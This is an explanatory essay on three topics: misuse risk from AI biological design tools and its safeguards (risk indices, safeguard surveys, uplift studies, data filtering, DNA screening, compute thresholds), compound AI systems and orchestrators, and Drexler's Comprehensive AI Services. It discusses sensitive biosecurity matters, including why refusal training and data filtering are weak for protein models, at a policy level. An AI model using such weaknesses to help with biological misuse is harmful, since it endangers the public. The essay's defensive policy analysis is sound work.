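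The risks from the two kinds of model overlap. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate danger, and it blames both language models and open-source biological tools for them. Sandbrink acknowledges that design tools would also widen access if their designs began to work without laboratory testing. Agents that operate the tools for a user could have the same effect. Language models can describe the small adjustments that laboratories seldom write down, but they can't give users manual skill, so some barriers remain.

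Sandbrink acknowledged that many of these risks were still speculative in 2023. They also don't apply equally to every biological model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that many of the tools only classify, interpret or check data. A judgement about "biological AI" as a whole is therefore not much use, and assessors have to examine each tool separately.

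### The Global Risk Index

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the misuse risk of AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools developed in 76 countries, though a later review gives 1,107. They chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. They gave each tool one score for capabilities relevant to misuse and another for maturity and availability, then combined the two.

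| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, some of the tools rated Red predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so a high rating is no sign that a tool's developers did anything wrong. It also doesn't mean anyone has misused the tool.

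*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that 61.5% of the tools rated Red, or eight of 13, were fully open source, and that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open component. Because only 13 tools were rated Red, reclassifying one would change the 61.5% figure by almost eight points. That figure also partly reflects the scoring. Availability counts towards the rating, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed tool with the same abilities.

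Chan and colleagues report that the Index also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. This suggests that developers were not holding back their riskier tools, since the more capable ones would then have been harder to obtain.

The researchers picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23% figure can't be generalised to all biological tools. If the 57 included every high-concern tool, such tools would make up about 1% of all 1,131. The true share may be higher, since nobody assessed the rest in the same depth.

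The scores also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will continuously search for new tools and assess them. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It will also include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models, though RAND stresses that this will not work as a safety certificate.

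### Few models have safeguards

With money from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 AI models used in biology, most of them released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards against misuse. The database includes the leading general-purpose language models, which raise the average. Among the biological models that are not language models, the share was 1.4%.

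Epoch AI published percentages, but together they imply approximate numbers of models:

| Type of model | Models | With documented safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | about 22 | about 21 | 95% |
| All other models | about 1,174 | about 17 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,196 | about 38 | 3.2% |

Of the 17 or so other models with safeguards, about 11 had received extra safety training after their main training, and about six had been trained on data that excluded certain dangerous sequences. Only one filtered requests or outputs during use, the method nearly all the language models relied on. Before release, developers had documented a risk assessment for only 2.5% of all the models and had tested only 2.3% for dangerous abilities. Most of the models in both groups were leading language models.

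The true share with safeguards may be slightly higher than Epoch AI's count. Language models extracted the details from most of the papers, and people then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. That check removes false reports but doesn't find safeguards that the language models missed. However, Epoch AI counted safeguards whether or not they worked. An earlier survey similarly found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological tools, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

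A low percentage is not alarming by itself. Universities develop most of these models, and one that predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat probably needs no safeguard. The number of the Index's 13 Red tools that lack safeguards would be much more useful. Epoch AI removed safeguard details from the public version of its database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate reason to ask.

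In the survey, about one model in five is an adaptation of an existing one, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. The choices that developers of a few popular base models make can therefore affect dozens of other models, which suggests that effort would have the most effect if it focused on those developers.

### The sceptical review

None of these counts is evidence that biological models have made an attack more likely. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that AI had done so and found very little. They examined one threat model in which language models help people find information and plan an attack, and another in which biological tools help people create new harmful agents. For both, they asked whether the theory was sound and whether anyone had a reliable way to test it.

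For language models, they found four studies:

| Study | Participants | Compared with internet access alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
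| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

The only clearly worrying study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure uplift. But a study of 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small.

Peppin and colleagues found even less evidence on biological tools. They knew of no case where someone had used one to cause real harm. The tools also had clear weaknesses. AlphaFold's predicted structures, for example, had proved less useful in drug design than structures measured in experiments. Training data is expensive to produce, and companies own much of it. Anyone with a dangerous design would still need specialist skills, equipment and materials. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people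 worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack.

They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to the danger. They recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release instead of testing models in isolation. The example of the two-step project showed why this recommendation is right.

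Their criticism of the methods has held up better than their reassurance. Newer studies use larger samples and separate computer work from laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly raise the number who finished, though it helped modestly with intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of purely computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

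These results fit the view that physical work is now the main barrier for beginners. But the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by December 2026, and they were chatbots, not biological models.

Biological models have improved as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, and across seven targets its designs attached 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. But Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. RAND researchers published a plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks in August 2026, and its lead author said of AI in biology generally that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

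Biological AI models still need more direct measurement. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, points out that a catalogue can record a model's size, openness and developer's claims, but these don't necessarily show what the model makes possible. Larger biological models, for example, don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Aharony wants experiments on questions whose answers would change policy, such as whether general-purpose AI will eventually make specialised biological models unnecessary, and how far a model's ability carries over to organisms missing from its training data.

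Aharony acknowledges several ways the proposal might be wrong. General-purpose systems could overtake the specialised models, in which case the research would add little to ordinary AI safety work. Laboratory skill might be such a barrier that better designs hardly matter. Some results might be too dangerous to publish, or even to produce. A single experiment might also show that the gap is unimportant.

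The hardest of these problems is that the research itself can be dangerous. Halstead explains that someone testing a chatbot usually checks whether it will pass on information that experts already have. A test of a biological model could produce information that nobody had before, and the only way to confirm it might be to make something harmful. Halstead therefore recommends that governments start by reviewing published papers, as the Global Risk Index did. Aharony prefers using harmless substitutes and tight security. Both approaches lose some accuracy, because a paper covers only what its authors chose to measure and a harmless organism may not behave like a harmful one.

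### Limiting access and filtering training data

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't work as well for biological models. Someone who asks a chatbot for help often reveals their purpose, whereas a protein model receives a sequence or structure that looks the same whether the user wants a medicine or a poison. Chan and colleagues therefore expect most of the protection to come from safeguards outside the model.

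They consider control over access the most important of these, because most of the others work only while the developer still runs the model. A developer can publish a harmless model in full, offer a riskier one only through an online interface, and reserve the riskiest for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Many biologists would dislike such limits, with good reason. Open models let scientists repeat each other's work and build on it, including work on vaccines and safety. Sandbrink warns that exclusive access could also deepen inequality between those who have a model and those who don't. Halstead adds that voluntary restraint is harder to organise than it would be among a few large companies, because many research groups in many countries develop these tools.

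The Index suggests a reasonable compromise of restricting only the tools that rate highest for dangerous capabilities. But this would mostly help with future models, because nobody can recall the eight Red tools that are already fully open.

Developers who intend to publish a model can instead leave certain data out of its training. The idea is that a model that has seen no proteins from viruses that infect people should be worse at predicting how those viruses behave, but just as good at everything else. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, and of the open version of ESM3, which works with proteins, both filtered their data this way. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such filtering is selective but not durable. It is therefore better seen as an extra obstacle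 to misuse than as a reason to consider an open model safe.

### Screening DNA orders

A biological design has to be made physically before it can hurt anyone. This usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Those companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A big advantage of this screening over safeguards on models is that it works the same way whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

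Companies began screening voluntarily, and until recently few governments required it. On 5 November 2026 the United States published a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will apply in full from about October 2027. The purchasing deadlines had not yet arrived in late November 2026, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

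Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was less sure that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for much of the work, would have enough money to do it on time. The policy also leaves out anyone who doesn't receive federal funds. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could close this gap with existing legal text. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will start screening all their customers anyway. That seems plausible, because a company with many federally funded customers may find one procedure easier to run than two.

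*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants synthetic DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, since a system that delays ordinary research would soon lose support.

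Screening will also have to improve as design tools do, because a list of known dangers is less useful against a design that resembles nothing on it. Sandbrink wants future screening to consider a protein's predicted shape as well as its sequence. Hunter reports a proposal from the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church to keep a secure record of all the DNA that companies make, so that investigators could trace a dangerous product to its origin. Google DeepMind has tried a watermark for AI-generated proteins that doesn't impair their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that could help suppliers judge what they are making.

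Even very good DNA screening would not address some dangers. Nicole Wheeler, who develops screening tools at the University of Birmingham, told Hunter that screening would hardly affect governments, because they can make their own DNA. Screening therefore mainly guards against wider access. It does much less to stop a government that wants a worse weapon, which is the main danger that design tools increase. DNA screening would also have been irrelevant to the molecules in the 2022 experiment, because companies make chemicals by other means.

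Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics too. RAND's plan, as Axios describes it, treats such preparation as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less tempting if it is likely to fail.

### Why rules based on computing power miss small models

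Lawmakers who want to regulate AI models need a way to decide which ones to cover, preferably before anyone misuses them. For language models, many have chosen the amount of computing power used in training. Developers can estimate it in advance, and more of it has generally produced more capable models.

The relationship between computing power and ability is much weaker in biology. Epoch AI found that progress seems to depend more on good data than on computing power, and this may be especially true of the abilities that matter for misuse. Biology models are also more varied, so the same amount of computing can produce very different abilities. A small model trained on excellent data about one dangerous property could be a greater concern than a huge general protein model.

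The first American attempt, an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, showed the difficulty. It required developers to report certain large AI models to the government, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed even that. Peppin and colleagues also objected that a developer could easily change the share of biological data in a model's training and so affect whether the rule applied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

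The European Union's AI Act is in force, and the European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A model that produces only protein sequences doesn't count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, however much computing went into it, because it can't generate language, images or video. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training. Halstead found in 2024 that biological tools fell outside both this category and the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that combined a language model with biological tools could be covered.

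In data collected by Epoch AI, biological models whose developers reported training compute used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the largest of these amounts and 100 million times the smallest.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold low enough to include the smallest models would cover work that a single graphics chip can do in a day or less, along with many harmless university projects. Regulators would have far more paperwork and still not know which models were dangerous.

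A rule based on what a model can do would fit the risk better than a limit on computing power, because it could cover only tools with specific dangerous abilities, whatever their size. Halstead suggests that governments regularly assess the published research and use the results to decide whether they need stricter rules, including a duty to seek approval before releasing especially risky tools. A rule based on abilities would be harder to enforce, because a developer can count arithmetic operations but may not know everything a new model can do.

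## When a combination of systems can do what its parts cannot

A regulator who tests AI models one at a time can miss abilities that appear only when someone connects the models. Many of these abilities are mundane. An English bookkeeper can use an invoice reader and a translation program together to find out how much to pay a German supplier, though neither program would be enough alone. Whether adding more programs would eventually produce general intelligence is a much harder question. It depends on how people connect the programs, and on whether one of the programs, or the people connecting them, already had general intelligence.

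### Four ways to combine systems

| Combination | What decides which part does which job | What it adds to the separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of tools | A person, every time | Convenience |
| Fixed pipeline | A designer, in advance | Results that take several steps, on tasks the designer foresaw |
| Orchestrator with specialists | A program, while the work is under way | Sequences of steps that nobody planned |
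| Parts trained together | The training process | Parts that have adapted to one another |

A collection of tools adds the least. Someone who translates a letter with one program and corrects its grammar with another gets a result that neither program could produce alone. But that person chose the tools, moved the text between them and judged the outcome, so any general ability is the person's.

In a fixed pipeline, a designer makes those choices once and writes them into the software. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "control logic" for the rules that determine which component handles an input, what information it receives and how to combine the results. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that even several copies of one model, each with different instructions,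 can sometimes produce outputs that a designer couldn't get from a single copy.

An orchestrator chooses which model to use as it works through a task. *SciOrch* (2026) describes one that divides the work on science questions among several general-purpose models. In six of nine subjects, it gave the most work to the model that scored best alone. In astronomy, however, it sent 58% of its requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on whole questions. *SciOrch* suggests this is because a model can be weaker on a whole question but still be the best at one part of it, such as reading a graph. This is plausible, but the way the orchestrator divided the work doesn't show that it chose well.

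Joining systems can also make them worse. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) reports what happened when an orchestrator learned to coordinate three language models of similar size:

| Test | Best of the three alone | Combination after one round of training | Combination after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.2% | 61.1% | 82.7% |
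| School mathematics | 90.0% | 69.1% | 94.0% |
| Programming | 72.4% | 67.0% | 88.4% |

At first, the combination of three models scored lower than the best of them on every test. After five rounds it scored 4 to 16 points higher, so the benefit came from learning to coordinate the models, not merely from having three.

Training all the parts together goes further, but it is difficult. In a single neural network, developers can calculate how each connection should change to reduce the final error. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that this calculation doesn't work for systems with components such as search engines or ordinary code, so developers use trial and error or ask a language model to suggest improvements. If they do train everything as one network, the result is hard to distinguish from a single model.

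### The arithmetic of pipelines

Suppose a pipeline processes an invoice in ten steps, from reading the scan to scheduling the payment, and each step works 95% of the time. The chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The office would get about four invoices in ten wrong, even though each step looks reliable.

Now suppose each step has a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. The step works first time in 95% of cases. In another 4% (80% of the remaining 5%), the checker catches the error, and the retry then works 95% of the time:

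chance that a step succeeds = 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

chance that all ten succeed = 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The pipeline now gets about one invoice in nine wrong, even though nobody has improved the programs that do the work. Even unlimited retries would raise the share of correct invoices only to 90%, because the checker would still miss a fifth of the errors. A checker that caught every error would raise it to 97.5% with a single retry.

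These figures assume that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely, and that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt. Real errors often share a cause. If the scan is smudged, a second reading will probably fail too. If retries worked only half the time, the total would drop from 89% to 74%.

Shared causes of failure can also make a pipeline more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. If 5% of scans are so bad that all ten steps fail on them, and every step succeeds on the rest, then each step is 95% reliable and so is the whole pipeline. The checkers would be useless, though, because retries on a bad scan would also fail.

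Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *OptAgent*, tested language-model agents on managing energy use in buildings and found signs that their errors had shared causes. Of almost 4,000 runs, half scored above 70% for accuracy and 46% scored below 30%. The researchers think a mistake in the initial plan usually ruined the later steps. Independent errors would normally leave more runs in the middle. However, some of the tasks needed only one tool, and those would tend to pass or fail outright anyway.

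### Known tasks and new ones

Even a perfectly reliable pipeline does only what its designer foresaw. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) gives a reason to think that a collection of pipelines covering every task a company has would still not be intelligent.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a given task. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The comparison must control for knowledge and practice because developers can raise a system's skill by adding more of either.

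A lookup table, for example, responds to each new situation by finding the most similar one it has stored and repeating the stored response. With enough examples it could play any video game well, yet it would be no better at anything unlike those examples. Similarly, an engineer can study one type of puzzle from an intelligence test and write a program that solves it, but Chollet says the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

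By this standard, a complete library of skills would be very useful but not intelligent. It would also be hard to keep complete. If a library covered every task today and 5% of tasks were replaced by new ones each year, it would cover only about 60% of tasks after ten years. A library that covered every future task would perform as well as a general system, but nobody could write it without knowing what those tasks were.

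The answer changes if the library's maintainers count as part of the system. Chollet notes that a system's ability to handle new situations looks different once its developer is included. A library plus a team of programmers can learn new skills, although the programmers do the learning. If software could replace the programmers, the library could extend itself. This possibility matters for Eric Drexler's argument that a full set of AI services would amount to general intelligence.

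Chollet acknowledges that his definition is not the only reasonable one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's own test, a set of abstract visual puzzles, may measure only skill at such puzzles.

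Chollet's assessment of the technology has held up less well. In 2019 he compared the neural networks of the time to lookup tables, though he allowed that later ones might do better, and they have. Fable 5.2 settled two unsolved questions about black holes, and it could not have been repeating stored answers because none existed. The distinction between having skills and acquiring them is still useful, but it no longer separates people from machines as neatly as it did.

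### Does the orchestrator already have to be general?

An orchestrator can put existing skills together in an order that nobody planned, which gets round some of the limits of a library. But this may make the argument circular:

1. Specialists add up to general intelligence only if something gives every task to the right ones.
2. To do that, an orchestrator has to understand every task.
3. Anything that understands every task is already general.

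If all this is true, the general intelligence was in the orchestrator from the start.

Contrary to the objection, a system can understand a task well enough to pass it on without understanding it well enough to do it. A hospital receptionist, for example, can send one patient to a heart specialist and another to an eye specialist without being able to treat either.

Assigning work also seems to be a skill of its own. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions with the help of web search, code and other models, including OpenAI's much larger and more capable GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the small model scored 37.1%. When GPT-5 assigned the work instead, with the same help available, it scored 21.2%, because it tended to pass the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family.

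A poor orchestrator can still ruin the work of good specialists. Jiang and colleagues paired five levels of orchestrator with five levels of specialist, and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. Weak orchestrators gave strong specialists the wrong jobs or put the jobs in the wrong order. One mid-sized model did worse than the smallest, possibly because it planned, but not well enough.

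The grid by Morris and colleagues rates breadth and strength separately, which helps to show how much of the objection holds. An orchestrator needs breadth because it has to make some sense of every task it is given, but it can be mediocre at most tasks if the specialists are strong. Claiming that specialists can make a broad but weak system strong is therefore not circular, though it would be circular to claim that they supply the breadth. When a problem is unfamiliar, working out how to divide it may be most of the work, in which case a mediocre orchestrator won't be enough.

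### Minsky, Fodor and the human mind

People had a similar argument about the human mind decades ago. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence needed no general-purpose part. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he promised to show how to "build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, though each was more like a small piece of a program than a modern AI agent.

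The theory came partly from work on a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that no single method worked by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from its camera alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

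Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, argues that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways of managing skills a person already has, so accumulating skills is not enough. For example, when someone pours water into a taller, thinner glass, one agent in a child's mind responds to the height and signals "more", while another responds to the width and signals "less". An older child also has a manager that gives no signal when the two conflict, so the child can judge by where the water came from.

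Chollet says Minsky saw the mind as a collection of relatively static programs. This seems unfair, because Minsky's theory deals with learning at length. But Singh reports that few people have tried to build much of it, and it still has no working example.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that only some of the mind consisted of specialised parts, or modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that the most important feature of Fodor's modules is that they can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. Vision is the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them.

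Fodor argued that general reasoning can't work this way:

1. General reasoning forms a person's beliefs.
2. Anything the person knows could be relevant to a belief, and the belief also has to fit with all the others.
3. A module can't consult everything the person knows.
4. So general reasoning is not modular.

Facts from astronomy can help answer a question in archaeology, and nobody could list all such connections in advance. The invoice pipeline has the same weakness. If a colleague's email mentions that the goods never arrived, the program that schedules payments will pay for them anyway, unless a designer thought to connect it to the email.

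Peter Carruthers replied by loosening the definition, so that a module can use some but not all outside information. Reasoning could then be modular, but only in a sense that Fodor had never denied. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection would have favoured a mind full of specialised systems, because they solve recurring problems faster and more reliably. *Modularity in Cognition*, by Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, describes how researchers extended the idea to reasoning, judgement and decision-making. Richard Samuels objected that a few general problem-solvers might do just as well if they had access to a library of specialised programs, which is close to how a chatbot with tools works.

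Fodor also raised a version of the circularity objection, arguing that if every part of the mind is specialised, something general still has to send each piece of information to the right part. Barrett answered by comparing the parts to enzymes, which bind only to molecules that fit them. The parts could put their results in a shared workspace, where each would pick up whatever suited it. In an office that worked this way, every program would check every incoming document and take the ones it recognised. This removes the need for an orchestrator, but a document that no program recognised would go unprocessed, so the reply works better for known tasks than for new ones.

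Another problem is how specialised systems could produce a thought that combines several subjects. Carruthers suggested that language might join their results. Composed systems can do something similar by passing results between their parts in plain English, but they normally use a general-purpose language model to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that convincing general arguments for a wholly modular mind are hard to find, and that little direct evidence supports one. Fodor seems to have the better case about people, but this doesn't settle what engineers can build, since a machine need not work like a brain.

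### Finding the source of the generality

Anyone who claims that a combination is more general than its parts should be able to explain what the parts could do, what the combination did, and where the extra generality came from. The definition of a composed system doesn't provide this information. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) defines compound AI systems partly by their purpose, which is to handle tasks too complex for a language model alone, but a system built for such tasks may still fail at them.

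Su and colleagues published enough results to apply the test to their own system. These are the scores on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Help available | Small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 23.4% |
| Search, code and other basic tools | 4.7% | 35.1% |
| Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| The same, after training as an orchestrator | 37.1% | not tested |

The small model improved by 33.9 points, of which basic tools added 1.5, access to other models added 25.9, and training added 6.5. The finished system scored only 2 points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, but it cost about 9 cents a question compared with 30 for GPT-5, averaged over this test and another.

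When Su and colleagues replaced the other models with a set that didn't include GPT-5, the score fell to 22%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new models were unfamiliar to the orchestrator. But the most likely explanation for the overall results is that the larger models supplied most of the general ability, and the orchestrator used it more cheaply and slightly better.

The building-management system looks less like a society of narrow specialists when examined the same way. Its 11 specialists are language models, each with a job description and access to some of the system's 72 tools. If none of them suits a task, the orchestrator can "hire" a new one by writing another job description. The new specialist gets its abilities from the language model's earlier training and from tools engineers have already built, so hiring one only resembles learning a new skill.

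The experiments with orchestrators all used general-purpose language models, so they can't show that narrow parts are enough to produce general intelligence. A system would be better evidence if every part of it was narrow, including the part that assigned the work, and it learned tasks that its parts weren't built for and its designers hadn't planned for.

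## Drexler's argument that a full set of AI services is general intelligence

A library of programs can take on a new kind of task only if somebody writes another program. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that a large set of AI systems would be generally intelligent if some of them could build new ones whenever the set lacked a needed ability. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

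The idea resembles Minsky's society of mindless parts, and Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler recalls that in about 1990 Minsky suggested writing up their discussions of AI safety, and says he put it off for decades.

Drexler argues against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the dangers of such an agent in *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler mostly uses "AGI" for an agent of this kind. In his alternative, a set of AI services can together do just as much. He calls the services "comprehensive" instead of "general" to avoid implying a single agent behind them.

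### What counts as a service

In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job with limited resources in limited time. Drexler's main example is a translation program, which takes in text in one language, returns text in another, and stops. To translate superbly, it might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

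A service can also be an agent. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to plan and make decisions but pursue limited goals.

A service in Drexler's sense may draw on knowledge of almost everything, so it is not the same thing as a narrow model. This matters for whether narrow systems can add up to a general one, because some of his services are already broad.

### From services to general intelligence

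Drexler's argument has five premises:

1. AI development produces services.
2. Software can match each task to a suitable service, even when there are a great many services.
3. When no service suits a task, a service that develops services can make one.
4. AI research and development consists of tasks, so services can take those over too.
5. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

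If all this is true, a well-connected set of services that can add to itself is generally intelligent, although no single agent runs it.

Drexler distinguishes two abilities that people call intelligence. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still seem intelligent. Software developers routinely separate learning from problem-solving by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. In the same way, a set of services can keep gaining abilities even if the translation program and the invoice reader never learn anything while they work, because the learning takes place in the services that build them.

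This partly meets Chollet's standard, under which a finished library of skills isn't intelligent but a library that includes its own programmers might be. Drexler's definition is less demanding, because a set of services could be general even if it needed a million examples to learn each new task. Chollet would call such a set unintelligent because it learned so inefficiently.

The argument for automating AI research is that if AI can gradually automate every human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research. The logic is sound, but it assumes that AI will be able to do everything people do, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI can become general. The argument does describe the form that general AI might take.

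Drexler expected the change to come piece by piece and thought it had begun. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described software that already designed parts of neural networks better than human specialists did. A senior person at DeepMind had told Drexler that the laborious job of choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, would always need human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which software did this better than people.

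Drexler expected people to keep supplying the important ideas for some time. But as services took over more of the building and testing, human work would shift towards describing what a system should do and judging how well it did. Better tools would speed up the search for still better tools. Bostrom and others had worried about this kind of feedback in a machine that rewrites its own code. In Drexler's version, one service builds another, so no system has to rewrite itself.

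### A map of tasks and services

A system with a service for every task still needs a way to find the right one. Drexler's solution uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that neural networks can produce to represent a picture, a sentence or a product. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, but with tens to thousands of dimensions, and training places similar things close together. Different kinds of things can also share a map. Researchers have put recipes and photographs of food on the same one, so that a photograph of a dish can be used to find a recipe for it.

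Drexler suggests putting tasks and services on the same map:

1. The system turns a request into coordinates that reflect the kind of job, the subject, the output and any limits, such as how fast the answer must come.
2. Each service also has coordinates, and training has placed it near the tasks it does well.
3. The system looks up the services nearest to the request and uses the best match.
4. If nothing is near enough, the request goes to a slower service that can train a new one.
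5. If that fails too, the request goes to research services, which search for new designs, training methods and data.

Each service covers a range of tasks, and more versatile services cover a wider range. The services that build other services cover the widest range. They can handle tasks that no other service covers, but they are slow and expensive the first time someone uses them for a task.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

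similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 if they point the same way. On a map with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random almost always score close to 0.

In an invented example of a task that falls into a gap between services, a village archive wants to transcribe handwritten baptism registers from the 1740s. Three coordinates measure how much a task involves handwriting, old language and tables, and this task is at (2, 2, 1). The system accepts a service only if its similarity to the task is at least 0.9.

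| Existing service | Coordinates | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of modern handwriting | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
| Reader of old printed books | (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| Reader of printed tables | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 |

None of them is close enough, so the request goes to the service that trains new services. That service starts from the handwriting reader. It asks the archivist for 200 pages with correct transcriptions, trains a new version overnight, and tests it on pages not used in training. The new reader then goes on the map at (2, 2, 1).

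A month later the archive sends some wills from the same decade. They contain no tables, so they are at (2, 2, 0). Their similarity to the new reader is 0.94, and the work can start at once. The first request was slow, but it also filled the gap for similar tasks.

Registers in a shorthand that nobody could read would be much harder, because there would be no correct transcriptions to learn from. The research services would have to find a method that worked without such examples, and they might fail.

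The lookup is easy to do on a large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds on one processor. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But a poor recommendation does a shop little harm, and Alibaba's success doesn't show that nearness on a map predicts whether a service will do a job properly. Translating a holiday leaflet and translating a contract may look like neighbouring tasks, although a small mistake matters far more in the contract. Drexler considers the map a useful way to think about services even if engineers find a better way to match them.

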